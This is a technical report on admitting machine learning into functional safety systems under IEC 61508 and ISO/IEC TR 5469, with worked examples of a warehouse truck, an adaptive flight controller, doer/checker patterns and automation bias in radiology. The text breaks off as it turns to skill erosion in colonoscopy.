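# Architectural patterns for admitting machine learning into safety functions

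## Safety functions, integrity levels and what machine learning changes

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with active protection, meaning systems that detect a hazardous situation and act on it. A fence around a robot is passive protection, but an interlock that cuts the robot's power when somebody opens the gate is part of functional safety. The field's main reference is IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. The process, railway, machinery and car industries have modelled their own standards on it.

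Engineers who follow these standards build protective systems from components whose behaviour they can specify in advance and then check. A machine learning component, such as a neural network trained to find people in camera images, can do things that no conventional sensor does. But nobody has specified how it should tell a person from a coat on a hook, so the usual evidence that the component works is missing. Designers who want the ability anyway have mostly relied on architecture, surrounding the learned component with other parts meant to prevent its mistakes from harming anyone.

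### What a safety function has to do

IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state for equipment in respect of a specific hazardous event, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, repeats this definition. A chemical plant therefore has one safety function against overpressure, another against overfilling, and so on, and each needs its own case. A safe state is one in which the risk is acceptable, which for most machines means standing still with the brakes on or the power off.

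Every safety function has a functionality and an integrity, which IEC (2022), in an overview of the standard, illustrates with a pressure vessel. The functionality, which comes from the hazard analysis, is that a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. The integrity, which comes from the risk assessment, is that the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. A valve that opens with perfect reliability at 3.6 bar meets the integrity requirement but has the wrong functionality.

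A demand is an occasion on which the function has to act. A dangerous failure stops the function from acting on demand. If the valve opens without a demand, the plant loses money, but this is a safe failure.

### Random and systematic failure

A safety function can fail because a part wears out, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a valve seizes. Engineers call these random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across many such parts is steady enough to use in calculations.

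A systematic failure results from a mistake in the specification, the design or the maintenance procedure. The mistake stays hidden until a triggering condition occurs, which according to the ILO Encyclopaedia may be a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition or incomplete data from a sensor. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, which reproduces a definition from an ISO report on reliability modelling, puts the probability of a systematic failure at 1 once its conditions hold. Preventing a repeat requires changing the design or the procedure, because a new unit of the same model would fail under the same conditions.

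When engineers built safety functions from relays, they worried mainly about wear. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic, and engineers shifted their attention to systematic failures. Some evidence supports that shift. IEC cites a study in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive traced 44% of 34 control-system incidents to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning. The sample is small, but on those figures about two thirds of the failures were in the system before it began operating.

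### The integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The measure used for each level depends on how often demands on the safety function occur. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sets the boundary at one demand a year. A function that faces demands less often than that operates in low-demand mode, and its measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). At one demand a year or more, it operates in high-demand mode, and the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). PFH also applies to functions that run continuously as part of normal operation.

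| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction at low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
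| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | more than 10, up to 100 |

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a PFD of 0.005, which lies in the SIL 2 band. It may fail once in 200 demands. If a demand comes once a year, the function fails to prevent the hazardous event about once in 200 years. The risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of the PFD, here 200.

A SIL combines a limit on the failure rate with requirements for how people develop the system, and these requirements grow stricter from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Lundteigen points out that PFD and PFH leave out some types of failure, and Pilz's *IEC 62061* explains that the hourly limits in that machinery standard apply only to random hardware failures. The development requirements address systematic failures, such as those caused by a wrong specification, which have no wear-out rate. IEC names systematic failures as the reason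 the levels exist. A function whose hardware meets the SIL 2 number therefore does not have SIL 2 unless its software was also developed to the SIL 2 requirements.

### A truck in a warehouse

One example is a driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work. The figures used for it are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The truck travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it stops in one second, over a distance of v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre. Each tenth of a second before the brakes engage adds 20 centimetres. The truck meets people 10 times an hour. Its safety function is to stop before it touches a person, its safe state is standing still with the brakes on, and every encounter is a demand. A camera feeds a learned detector, which misses the person in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. The target is at most one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper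 limit of SIL 2.

Suppose the detector is all there is. Then:

10 encounters per hour × 0.001 misses per encounter = 0.01 dangerous failures per hour

That is one every 100 hours, or roughly one a fortnight for a truck that works a single shift. The target is 0.000001 per hour, so the detector produces 10,000 times too many. (The sum counts every miss as dangerous. In reality some people will jump out of the way, but a pedestrian's reflexes are no part of the truck's safety function.)

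The table's low-demand column applies only to functions that face less than one demand a year. A truck that runs round the clock faces 87,600, or 10 an hour, so the hourly column applies. At that rate, a function that misses 1 demand in 1,000 fails 0.01 times an hour, which is 1,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. A supplier using the low-demand column could wrongly claim SIL 2 performance for the same function, because a failure probability of 10⁻³ falls inside that column's SIL 2 band.

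To close the gap with the detector alone, its developers would have to reduce misses from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 10 million. Perhaps they could, but convincing an assessor that they had is a separate problem. What assessors accept from ordinary software helps explain why.

### How conventional software earns a level

Nobody calculates a failure rate for ordinary safety software. Instead, the case for its safety rests on how it was developed. Lundteigen describes the usual sequence, which engineers draw as a V. On the way down, the team writes a safety requirements specification, derives software requirements from it, then produces an architecture, a system design and a design for each module, and writes the code at the bottom. On the way up, it tests the modules singly, then together, then as a system, and finally validates the result against the requirements at the top. At every step,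 somebody verifies the output by comparing it with what the previous step required.

Traceability links the development steps. One of Lundteigen's examples starts from the requirement that the software shall trip a reactor on high pressure. The architecture assigns the pressure measurement to a safety input module and the shutdown logic to a particular controller. The detailed design specifies the pressure transmitter (PT-101), its location (node 3, rack 1, card 2, channel 5) and the valve that has to move (XV-101). An assessor can trace the requirement down to the wiring, or trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves, and code that serves no requirement should not be in the program.

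The level then determines how rigorous each step must be. At all four levels the standard highly recommends programming languages that let the team avoid features such as pointers, recursion and unconditional jumps, and a team that doesn't follow a "highly recommended" measure has to explain why. Systematic checking of error-prone parts of the language becomes highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Lundteigen also cites ABB's controllers, on which engineers may write safety programs in a high-level text language but may not use loops. Independent assessors review the work before the system starts up. The restrictions deliberately keep the software simple, because people can understand a simple program well enough to check it completely.

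The team ends up with an argument that mistakes had many chances to be found and that few can remain. This argument does not establish a failure rate, but it does require a specification of the software that is precise enough at every level for someone to notice a departure from it.

### Where a learned component leaves that route

At the top of the V, "detect any person in the truck's path" is a fine requirement for the truck's detector. The next step down would be to specify which patterns of pixels amount to a person, and no engineer can write that out. The developers instead collect labelled images and let training find the pattern, so the training data give the specification only implicitly, as Lundteigen puts it. The finished network consists of a great many numerical weights, none of which can be traced to a requirement. A reviewer could therefore read every line of the program that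 runs the network, find no errors, and still not know whether the network will detect a man kneeling beside a rack.

Training data are a poor substitute for a specification. ISO/IEC warns that a model is wrong if its training data omit important cases, and that accumulating common observations can skew a model away from rare but real ones. Nobody can check whether the data are complete without an independent definition of completeness.

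Machine learning also weakens testing in a related way. The pressure trip has one threshold, and a tester who tries values just below and just above 2.6 bar learns nearly everything about it, since the code treats all values on one side alike. Nobody can list such regions for camera images, and two pictures that look the same to a person may fall on different sides of the network's decision. Testers must therefore rely on statistical testing, in which they run the detector through many encounters and count the misses.

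For the truck to meet its target on the detector alone, the detector must miss fewer than 1 in 10 million encounters. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 30 million encounters without a single miss (the number n at which (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ falls to 0.05). At 10 encounters an hour, that would take one truck 3 million hours, or more than 340 years. A hundred trucks could do it in about three and a half years, but the encounters would have to be independent of each other and typical of the warehouses where the truck will work. If the developers retrain the network, they have a new component and must start the count again.

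The detector's misses are systematic failures, although "misses 1 person in 1,000" sounds like a random failure rate. A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same image every time. Its misses look random because the conditions that trigger them occur at irregular times. The miss rate therefore depends on the warehouse as well as the detector. Suppose the detector always misses people who kneel with their backs to the truck, and nobody else, and that 1 encounter in 1,000 involves such a person. The miss rate is then 1 in 1,000. If that share rises to 1 encounter in 50 during the annual stocktaking, the miss rate becomes twenty times higher, even though the detector hasn't changed.

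Taking more images doesn't help much. The camera may deliver ten in the second before contact, but the person is kneeling in all ten, so a detector that misses the person in one image because of their posture is likely to miss them in the others. Treating the images as ten independent chances of detection gives a very small but meaningless probability of failure.

The learned component therefore has no proper place in the standard's scheme. Under that scheme, developers count random failures and rely on disciplined development to keep systematic ones too rare to need counting. The detector's errors are systematic, and its developers know that a fair number remain. Comparing 0.01 per hour with the SIL 2 limit, as above, therefore understates the detector's shortfall, since even a good figure would meet only half of what a SIL requires.

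### What the standards allow, and why architecture carries the claim

Programmable controllers once faced similar objections. Lundteigen recalls that when they arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that anyone should use them for safety. Software was less transparent than relays, its faults could lie hidden for years, and there was no accepted way to develop it. The industry responded with IEC 61508, and programmable controllers are now ordinary safety equipment. Learned components may one day become so too. The precedent is limited, though, because a person could always write down how a shutdown program behaves, and the industry lacked the discipline to do it well.

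On Lundteigen's reading, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with the technology, and that some of them forbid it. IEC gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for the vote on the hardware part of a third edition of IEC 61508, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication early in 2027.

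The new edition will admit such algorithms only in part if it keeps to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft sorts them into classes. Class I comes under the standard as it stands, and class II only with the additional requirements of a separate, unfinished specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 3 of that specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. The draft scope offers very little for class III beyond a note that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class. A designer may therefore be able to show to SIL 2 that the truck's processor calculates correctly, but not that the resulting judgement is correct.

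A SIL belongs to a safety function, as both IEC and Lundteigen stress, and a function usually involves several parts. The truck needs SIL 2 for stopping in front of people, but the designer does not have to get it from the detector. If another part catches the detector's misses, and if people can specify, trace and verify that part in the ordinary way, then that part can support most of the SIL 2 claim. IEC 61508 has rules for combining the integrity of several parts. ISO/IEC lists four architectural options for this: switching to a backup, constraining the output with a supervision function, using redundant and diverse channels, and designing on the basis of statistical evaluation.

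For the truck, the other part may let through no more than 1 in 10,000 of the detector's misses, because 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour. The 1 in 10,000 limit must hold specifically in encounters where the detector has already failed. A second part with an excellent record over all encounters does not help if it also fails to detect people who kneel.

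## Choosing a pattern for a given hazard

The right second part depends on the hazard. A designer whose machine has three hazards makes the choice three times, and may end up with three different arrangements around the same learned component. Four questions cover the options. Their order matters because each "no" tends to leave more of the safety claim dependent on training.

### The four questions

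If a conventional function can control the hazard, the learned component can stay outside the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes this arrangement in its scope, as the use of non-AI safety functions to ensure the safety of AI-controlled equipment.

If not, the next question is whether there is a conventional backup to switch to. If there is, a monitor can watch the learned component and trigger the switch when something goes wrong. The backup can be much cruder than the component it replaces, and ISO/IEC accepts even a null action such as turning off the power. But this pattern works only if the monitor recognises the problem early enough for the backup to bring the machine to a safe state, allowing for the time a heavy machine keeps moving after the decision to switch.

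If not, the designer may be able to compute a safe subset of actions. The learned component then chooses freely within the subset, and a conventional supervisor blocks everything outside it. ISO/IEC warns that simple limits can be so tight that the component behaves like the limiter, leaving no reason to use machine learning.

If the answer is still no, only redundant learned channels and statistical evidence remain. Several learned components, made as different from each other as possible, vote on the output, and testers estimate how often the whole arrangement fails. According to ISO/IEC, such testing gives a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper bound. The interval holds only if the test data are similar enough to the data the machine receives in service.

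ISO/IEC also suggests overrepresenting rare, severe events in the data, in proportion to their risk. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 encounters in the warehouse involves a kneeling person, and testers of the truck's detector raise this to 50 in every 1,000 in the test. A detector that always misses kneeling people then fails 5% of the test, so the testers find the weakness quickly. They must weight the result back to 1 in 1,000 before using it as a miss rate for the warehouse.

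| Question | Pattern if the answer is yes | Where TR 5469 covers it | What the designer still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a conventional function do the safety job? | Machine learning stays outside the safety function | Scope | The conventional function acts in time |
| Is there a conventional backup? | Monitor and switch | Clause 10.2.2 | The monitor trips early enough for the backup to work |
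| Can the designer compute a safe subset of actions? | Supervisor with limits | Clause 10.2.3 | The limits are right for the way the machine moves |
| None of these? | Diverse learned channels with statistical evidence | Clauses 10.2.4 and 10.2.5 | The channels rarely fail together, and the tests resemble service |

The draft of TR 5469, as presented in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), reserved redundancy for cases where neither a backup nor safe limits exist. The published version doesn't prescribe this order. A note in clause 10.2 describes backups, limits and redundancy as options that can coexist or replace one another. The order is still sensible, because people can specify a brake or a speed limit but not a second neural network.

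The order in which the designer considers the backup and the limits matters less, because the two can be combined. ISO/IEC describes a design in which a mathematically derived limit triggers a switch to a conventional controller.

### The truck's answers

The truck's most obvious hazard is hitting someone in the aisle ahead. A laser scanner can measure the distance to whatever is in front of the truck without recognising what it is. Suppose the scanner and the brake controls take a quarter of a second to react. At 2 m/s the truck covers 0.5 metres in that time and another metre while braking, so the scanner must trigger a stop when anything comes within 1.5 metres (a real design would add a margin).

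A conventional function can therefore be enough for this hazard. The camera and its learned detector can still make the truck slow down early near people, which avoids some hard braking, but nobody's safety depends on them. Neither the scanner nor the camera can protect someone who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, because the rack hides the person until then. The remedy is to lower the truck's speed at the ends of aisles.

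Picking up a pallet is harder. The truck has to drive up to the pallet and push its forks in, but the scanner stops the truck as soon as the pallet comes within 1.5 metres. Engineers can mute the scanner for the approach, so that the truck ignores part of the scanner's field, but then it may crush a person standing in front of the pallet. The conventional function is therefore no longer sufficient. The brakes still work as a backup, but the monitor that triggers them would have to tell a person's legs from a pallet, and again nobody can specify how to do that.

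The designer can, however, compute a safe subset of actions. Let a learned controller steer the approach, and let a conventional limiter hold the speed to 0.3 m/s while the scanner is muted. The stopping distance is then:

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.3²/(2 × 2) = 0.075 + 0.0225 = 0.0975 metres

A contact strip on the front of the truck that triggers the brakes and can compress by 10 centimetres is therefore just deep enough. It would be far too shallow at 2 m/s, when the truck needs 1.5 metres to stop, so the claim depends on both the speed limit and the strip. It also depends on the risk assessment accepting light contact for this hazard.

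The warehouse owner may object that this adds about four seconds per pallet, since the truck takes 5 seconds to cover the last 1.5 metres at 0.3 m/s, against about 1.25 seconds if it arrives at full speed and brakes at the last moment. To avoid the delay, the designer would have to rely on redundant learned detectors and show that the second rarely misses the people whom the first misses, and few owners would think the time saved justifies this.

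### An aircraft that cannot stop

Every solution for the truck ends with it stopped. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, and turning off its power would cause the accident the safety function is meant to prevent.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, gives the example of the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. A neural network adjusted the commands of the aircraft's conventional flight controller. One aim was to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft had lost some of its control surfaces, for instance through battle damage. Engineers call this adaptive control, and in some versions the network keeps learning during flight.

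If the hazard is loss of control, a conventional controller can prevent it while the aircraft is intact, as it does on other aircraft. It may not be able to after damage, which is why NASA tried a neural network.

A backup that disconnects the network and returns to the conventional controller has to fly the aircraft until it lands, whereas the truck's brakes have to work for one second. The backup must therefore be fail-operational, meaning that it can keep performing its function after a fault. It must also take over before the aircraft reaches a state from which the conventional controller cannot recover. On a badly damaged aircraft, the backup may have no working flight controls to use. Ladkin recalls United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 that lost all its aerodynamic controls in 1989, leaving the crew to steer with engine thrust.

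Limits on the network's output have the same problem. To calculate how far the network may safely alter a command, a designer must know how the aircraft responds, and damage changes that response. Limits calculated for the intact aircraft may be too loose after the damage, or may block the unusual command that would save it.

The remaining options are redundancy and statistics. Ladkin quotes two specialists who wrote in 2010 that engineers verified such controllers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs many randomly drawn cases. The results apply to the network the engineers simulated. If it keeps learning, its behaviour moves away from what they tested, and ISO/IEC warns that this undermines verification.

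NASA's flights had human pilots and took place over thinly populated desert, which reduced the number of people at risk from a failure. A passenger aircraft can't limit the risk in this way. Its designer could restrict the network to conditions in which the conventional controller can still take over, but this gives up much of the benefit. The network could reasonably also be used when conventional control has already failed, because it can hardly make the situation worse. However, comparing those two risks doesn't establish a SIL for the function. This use also requires a reliable way to recognise the damage, so that the network doesn't intervene on an undamaged aircraft.

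### Other catalogues of patterns

*SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) presents a design tool that chooses safety patterns, processors and schedules together. The tool isn't specific to machine learning, but its catalogue contains five variants of the doer/checker pattern, in which one component (the doer) does the work and another (the checker) tests whether the output is plausible. This pattern can reduce costs because a checker developed to a high SIL can allow a more complicated doer to have a lower one.

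| Doer/checker variant | Levels | Where the checker runs | Faults covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-SIL | SIL 1–2 | On another processor core | Random hardware |
| Same-CPU | SIL 1–2 | On the doer's core | Systematic |
| Low-SIL diverse | SIL 1–2 | On a separate card with a different type of core | Both |
| High-SIL isolated | SIL 3 | On a separate card | Random hardware |
| Mixed-SIL | SIL 3–4 | Two checkers, on separate cards with different types of core | Both |

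The low-SIL and same-CPU variants have the same structure and differ only in where the checker runs, which determines the faults it can catch. A designer therefore cannot finish choosing a pattern before deciding on the hardware. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki tested this on nine benchmark cases. In at least one case, each rule that fixed the patterns first either failed to give a workable design or gave a more expensive one than searching over patterns and hardware together. The prices were illustrative, so the result is better evidence for choosing the two together than for any particular saving.

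Where software runs matters even more when one component is learned. If software for different SILs runs on one processor, IEC 61508 requires developers to bring all of it up to the highest level unless they can show that the parts are independent. If the truck's learned controller shared a core with the SIL 2 speed limiter without evidence of independence, the controller would also have to meet the SIL 2 development requirements, which it cannot do. The designer therefore has to give the limiter its own processor or use certified partitioning, which keeps programs on the same core from interfering with each other.

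Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki exclude design faults that reappear in every implementation of the software, so "systematic" in the table does not cover them. A detector's failure to detect kneeling people is such a fault, because running the same network on a different processor does not correct it. SafeDSE also does not compute failure rates, so a pattern's SIL range shows the levels at which a designer may consider it but does not establish that the resulting design achieves them.

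None of the five variants is fail-operational, so none would be enough for the aircraft. The catalogue has two fail-operational patterns. One switches to a single spare channel, and Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki admit it only up to SIL 1. The other uses two pairs of channels and reaches SIL 3 and 4, but it covers only random hardware faults. In a separate pattern, three different versions vote, which can mask a fault in one of them. This pattern comes closest to addressing the last of the four questions, but it depends on the versions not sharing the same mistake.

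Two other efforts are tied to particular industries. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. ISO (2026) lists February proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and the other on general requirements. Both are at the earliest stage of work, so car designers should expect changes. SAFEXPLAIN is a European project on deep learning in cars, trains and satellites. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), it aims to make such software certifiable despite its lack of transparency and dependence on data.

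### How much weight TR 5469 can bear

ISO/IEC published TR 5469, a technical report, in January 2024. It is informative and contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it. Ladkin points out that courts and other outside bodies may still treat such documents as evidence of accepted practice. Kindermann (2023), who worked on the report, described it on a mailing list as a way for AI and safety specialists to find a common language, and acknowledged that it gives no clear metric for expected integrity. A designer can therefore cite it to support the choice of a pattern, but not to support a SIL.

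The successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements, including some on architectures, and ISO/IEC intends it to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance on the same subjects, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and part 3 is the set of examples that was open for comment until April. None appears to have been published by early October 2026.

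Ladkin mainly criticises how TR 5469 describes AI. ISO/IEC divides an AI system into a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm, which draws inferences from it. The algorithm supposedly contains little knowledge of the application, so developers can often handle it under IEC 61508 like other software. Ladkin objects that an adaptive flight controller doesn't fit this description. The network is inside the controller, the controller contains all the system's knowledge of its goals, and a wrong command from it can cause harm directly. He concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive control.

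Part of Ladkin's criticism is weaker than he suggests. He calls it an irreconcilable difference that the algorithm in TR 5469 outputs a prediction while a controller outputs commands, but he also notes that ISO/IEC gives prediction only as an example. ISO/IEC could also answer that the network's weights are the model and the program that runs them is the algorithm. That answer works for a network with fixed weights, but less well for one that learns in flight, because the program then changes the weights and so affects safety in a way that ordinary software checks would not reveal. Nobody seems to have published a reply to Ladkin.

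The criticism does little to weaken the selection procedure, because the passages Ladkin quotes concern what is inside an AI system, while the options in clause 10.2 concern what a designer puts around it. Ladkin argues that any safety function for an adaptive controller must sit between the controller and the actuators, which is also where a supervisor with limits belongs.

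## Keeping machine learning out of the safety function: control and advisory roles

A learned component outside the safety function usually either runs the machine or process in ordinary operation, while a separate conventional system protects people, or advises a person who makes the decision. The safety claim rests on the conventional system or the person, but the learned component can still affect how often accidents happen.

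### Control and the demand rate

Suppose the pressure vessel described earlier has a relief function with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001. An ordinary controller keeps the pressure well below the limit of 2.6 bar, and a disturbance pushes it over about once in two years. Then:

0.5 demands per year × 0.001 = 0.0005 accidents per year

That is one accident in 2,000 years. The owner now installs a learned optimiser to increase output. The process yields more at higher pressure, so the optimiser runs the vessel closer to the limit, and disturbances that used to be harmless now push it over 5 times a year:

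5 demands per year × 0.001 = 0.005 accidents per year

The plant's expected accident rate is now one every 200 years, ten times the earlier rate, even though the relief function has not changed and the optimiser is not part of it.

At 5 demands a year, the relief function has also left low-demand mode, and the multiplication becomes less accurate. It treats every demand as a new chance of failure, which overestimates accidents if the function fails only when a part has worn out unnoticed. If technicians test the parts once a year, a hidden failure lasts half a year on average, so a PFD of 0.001 corresponds to 0.002 hidden failures a year. The first demand after a hidden failure causes an accident, and the owner then repairs the part. Each hidden failure causes at most one accident, so the total stays below 0.002 a year however often demands occur. At 5 demands a year, it is about 0.0016.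 The hourly failure rate is therefore the better measure when demands are frequent.

Systematic failures have no such limit. If the specification omits one way the pressure can rise, the relief function may fail every time the pressure rises that way. An optimiser can make this more likely by running the process at combinations of temperature and flow that the hazard analysis did not cover. For example, the relief valve is specified to open within 2 seconds, but if the pressure climbs faster than the analysts assumed, a valve that meets this specification may open too late. The owner therefore has to revisit the hazard analysis as well as the demand rate.

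The truck shows both effects. It meets 10 people an hour, so it would soon hit somebody if its laser scanner had a hidden fault. If a learned route planner doubles these encounters by choosing busier aisles, accidents from worn-out scanner parts hardly increase, because nearly every hidden fault already leads to one. But the planner may also double how often someone steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, where even a working scanner cannot prevent a collision.

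The usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469 account for this. A component at Level D has no effect on the safety function because it is sufficiently separated from it and its behaviour is sufficiently controlled. A component at Level C is outside the function but can affect it indirectly, for example by raising or lowering the demand rate. The optimiser therefore belongs at Level C even if it runs on its own computer and cannot alter the relief function's settings.

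A learned component can also lower the demand rate, as the truck's camera does by slowing the truck near people. Level C covers such extra risk reduction as long as the risk stays acceptable if the component fails. A designer who cites the camera to justify a less reliable scanner breaks that condition, and the learned detector becomes part of the safety case again.

The plant's owner can check the demand rate by counting demands. If the true rate is 0.5 a year, three or more demands will occur in the same year about once in 70 years. If it is 5 a year, this will happen in about 7 years out of 8. A rule that restores the old controller after the third demand in a year would therefore seldom remove a harmless optimiser and would usually catch a harmful one in its first year. Counting how often the pressure passes a lower warning level would give earlier evidence.

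*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners of infrastructure such as power plants and waterworks to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, and to make sure that conventional automation or manual control can take over. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with other American agencies and partners in six more countries.

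### What a human barrier needs

A person's decision can count as protection. ISO/IEC points out that the definition of functional safety includes "other risk reduction measures", which can be non-technical. But a person can prevent an accident only under certain conditions.

The person needs enough time to react. At 2 m/s, the truck covers the last 1.5 metres before contact in 0.75 seconds, so nobody watching a screen could reliably stop it. The same problem arises when an automated car asks its driver to take over.

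The warehouse's charging room is a better place for a human barrier. Suppose a learned model analyses the current and voltage of each charging truck battery, and warns an attendant half an hour before an overheating battery could catch fire. That gives the attendant time to walk over and disconnect it. The attendant also needs independent information to check the warning, such as a thermometer that does not feed the model. Without it, they can only accept the model's judgement or guess. They also need the authority to disconnect a battery without asking a manager who wants the truck back in service, and enough practice to do it correctly under pressure.

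In layer of protection analysis, a method for adding up a plant's defences against one hazardous event, process engineers usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with reducing the risk by a factor of ten, which means they assume the operator fails 1 time in 10. This is modest, as SIL 1 requires a failure probability below 0.1. The credit applies only if the alarm is clear, the response is simple, and neither depends on the equipment whose failure caused the problem.

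False alarms can undermine the barrier even when these conditions hold. Suppose the warehouse charges 40 batteries a day, or 14,600 a year, and the model gives a false warning on 1 charge in 100. If a battery overheats once every two years, the attendant receives 292 false warnings for every real one. After the first hundred or so, many attendants would stop hurrying to respond. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error, and it advises owners to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones.

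### Automation bias

The factor of ten assumes that the operator judges the situation independently, but people who receive automated advice often don't. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning. The attendant may ignore a hot smell because the model has raised no alarm, much as the safety driver of an Uber test car stopped watching the road in 2018. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The attendant may disconnect a healthy battery even though the thermometer shows a normal temperature. In the charging room, an error of commission only delays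 a truck, while an error of omission may lead to a fire. In other settings, an error of commission can be just as dangerous, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly wrong advice affects trained professionals. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below gives a risk reduction factor for the wrong suggestions, calculated as the reciprocal of the share of those images that the radiologists rated incorrectly.

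| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Implied risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.2 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.8 |

To serve as a barrier with a factor of ten, readers would have needed to give correct ratings in 90% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Even the very experienced readers were far below that.

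The result does not translate directly into a figure for operators. A wrong BI-RADS category is not necessarily a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how readers respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product. The error rate, 12 in 40, is also high. Rarer errors might do less damage in total, but people may be less inclined to check a system that is almost always right.

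Other experiments found weaker effects, at least among experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of inexperienced readers' ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings. The figures also cover only errors of commission, so they don't show whether experts would notice an aneurysm that the AI missed.

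Warning people about the problem may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. The review also reports that an AI assistant in pathology improved overall performance but misled readers on hard cases. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, describes the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which users reject the information an algorithm provides. The societies note that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that a human reader and an AI tool will catch each other's mistakes.

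### What the pair can claim

Automation bias changes the sum for the charging room. Suppose the model misses 1 overheating battery in 100, and an attendant working without it misses 1 in 10. If the two fail independently, the probability that both miss a battery is:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

But the attendant, like the second part on the truck, has to be judged on the cases that the first has missed. Suppose the attendant fails 80% of the time when the model has wrongly stayed silent, roughly as often as the inexperienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions. The result is:

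0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

This is eight times the first figure. The 80% comes from a very different task, so it only illustrates how sensitive the claim is to this assumption.

Even so, 0.008 is much better than the attendant's 0.1 without the model, assuming the attendant always acts on a correct warning. The advice is therefore worth having, provided the model misses only 1 battery in 100. If the model misses more than 1 in 8, the pair does worse than the attendant alone, because 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. A new type of battery, unlike those in the training data, could raise the miss rate that far without anyone noticing.

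A designer can't show, in the way IEC 61508 requires for a safety component, that the model's miss rate will stay at 1 in 100. The defensible course is to count the model and the attendant as one barrier and claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for them together. Claiming tenfold for the attendant and a further reduction for the model would treat the attendant's judgement as independent of the model, which it probably isn't.

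According to The ASCO Post's *AI Based Decision Support Systems for Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues have suggested ways to reduce the bias, including displaying the probability of each output, teaching radiologists how the system reasons, and making sure that radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of these measures, so a designer can adopt them but shouldn't claim extra risk reduction for them.

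### Does advice erode skill?

An operator who has relied on advice for months may also become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen.

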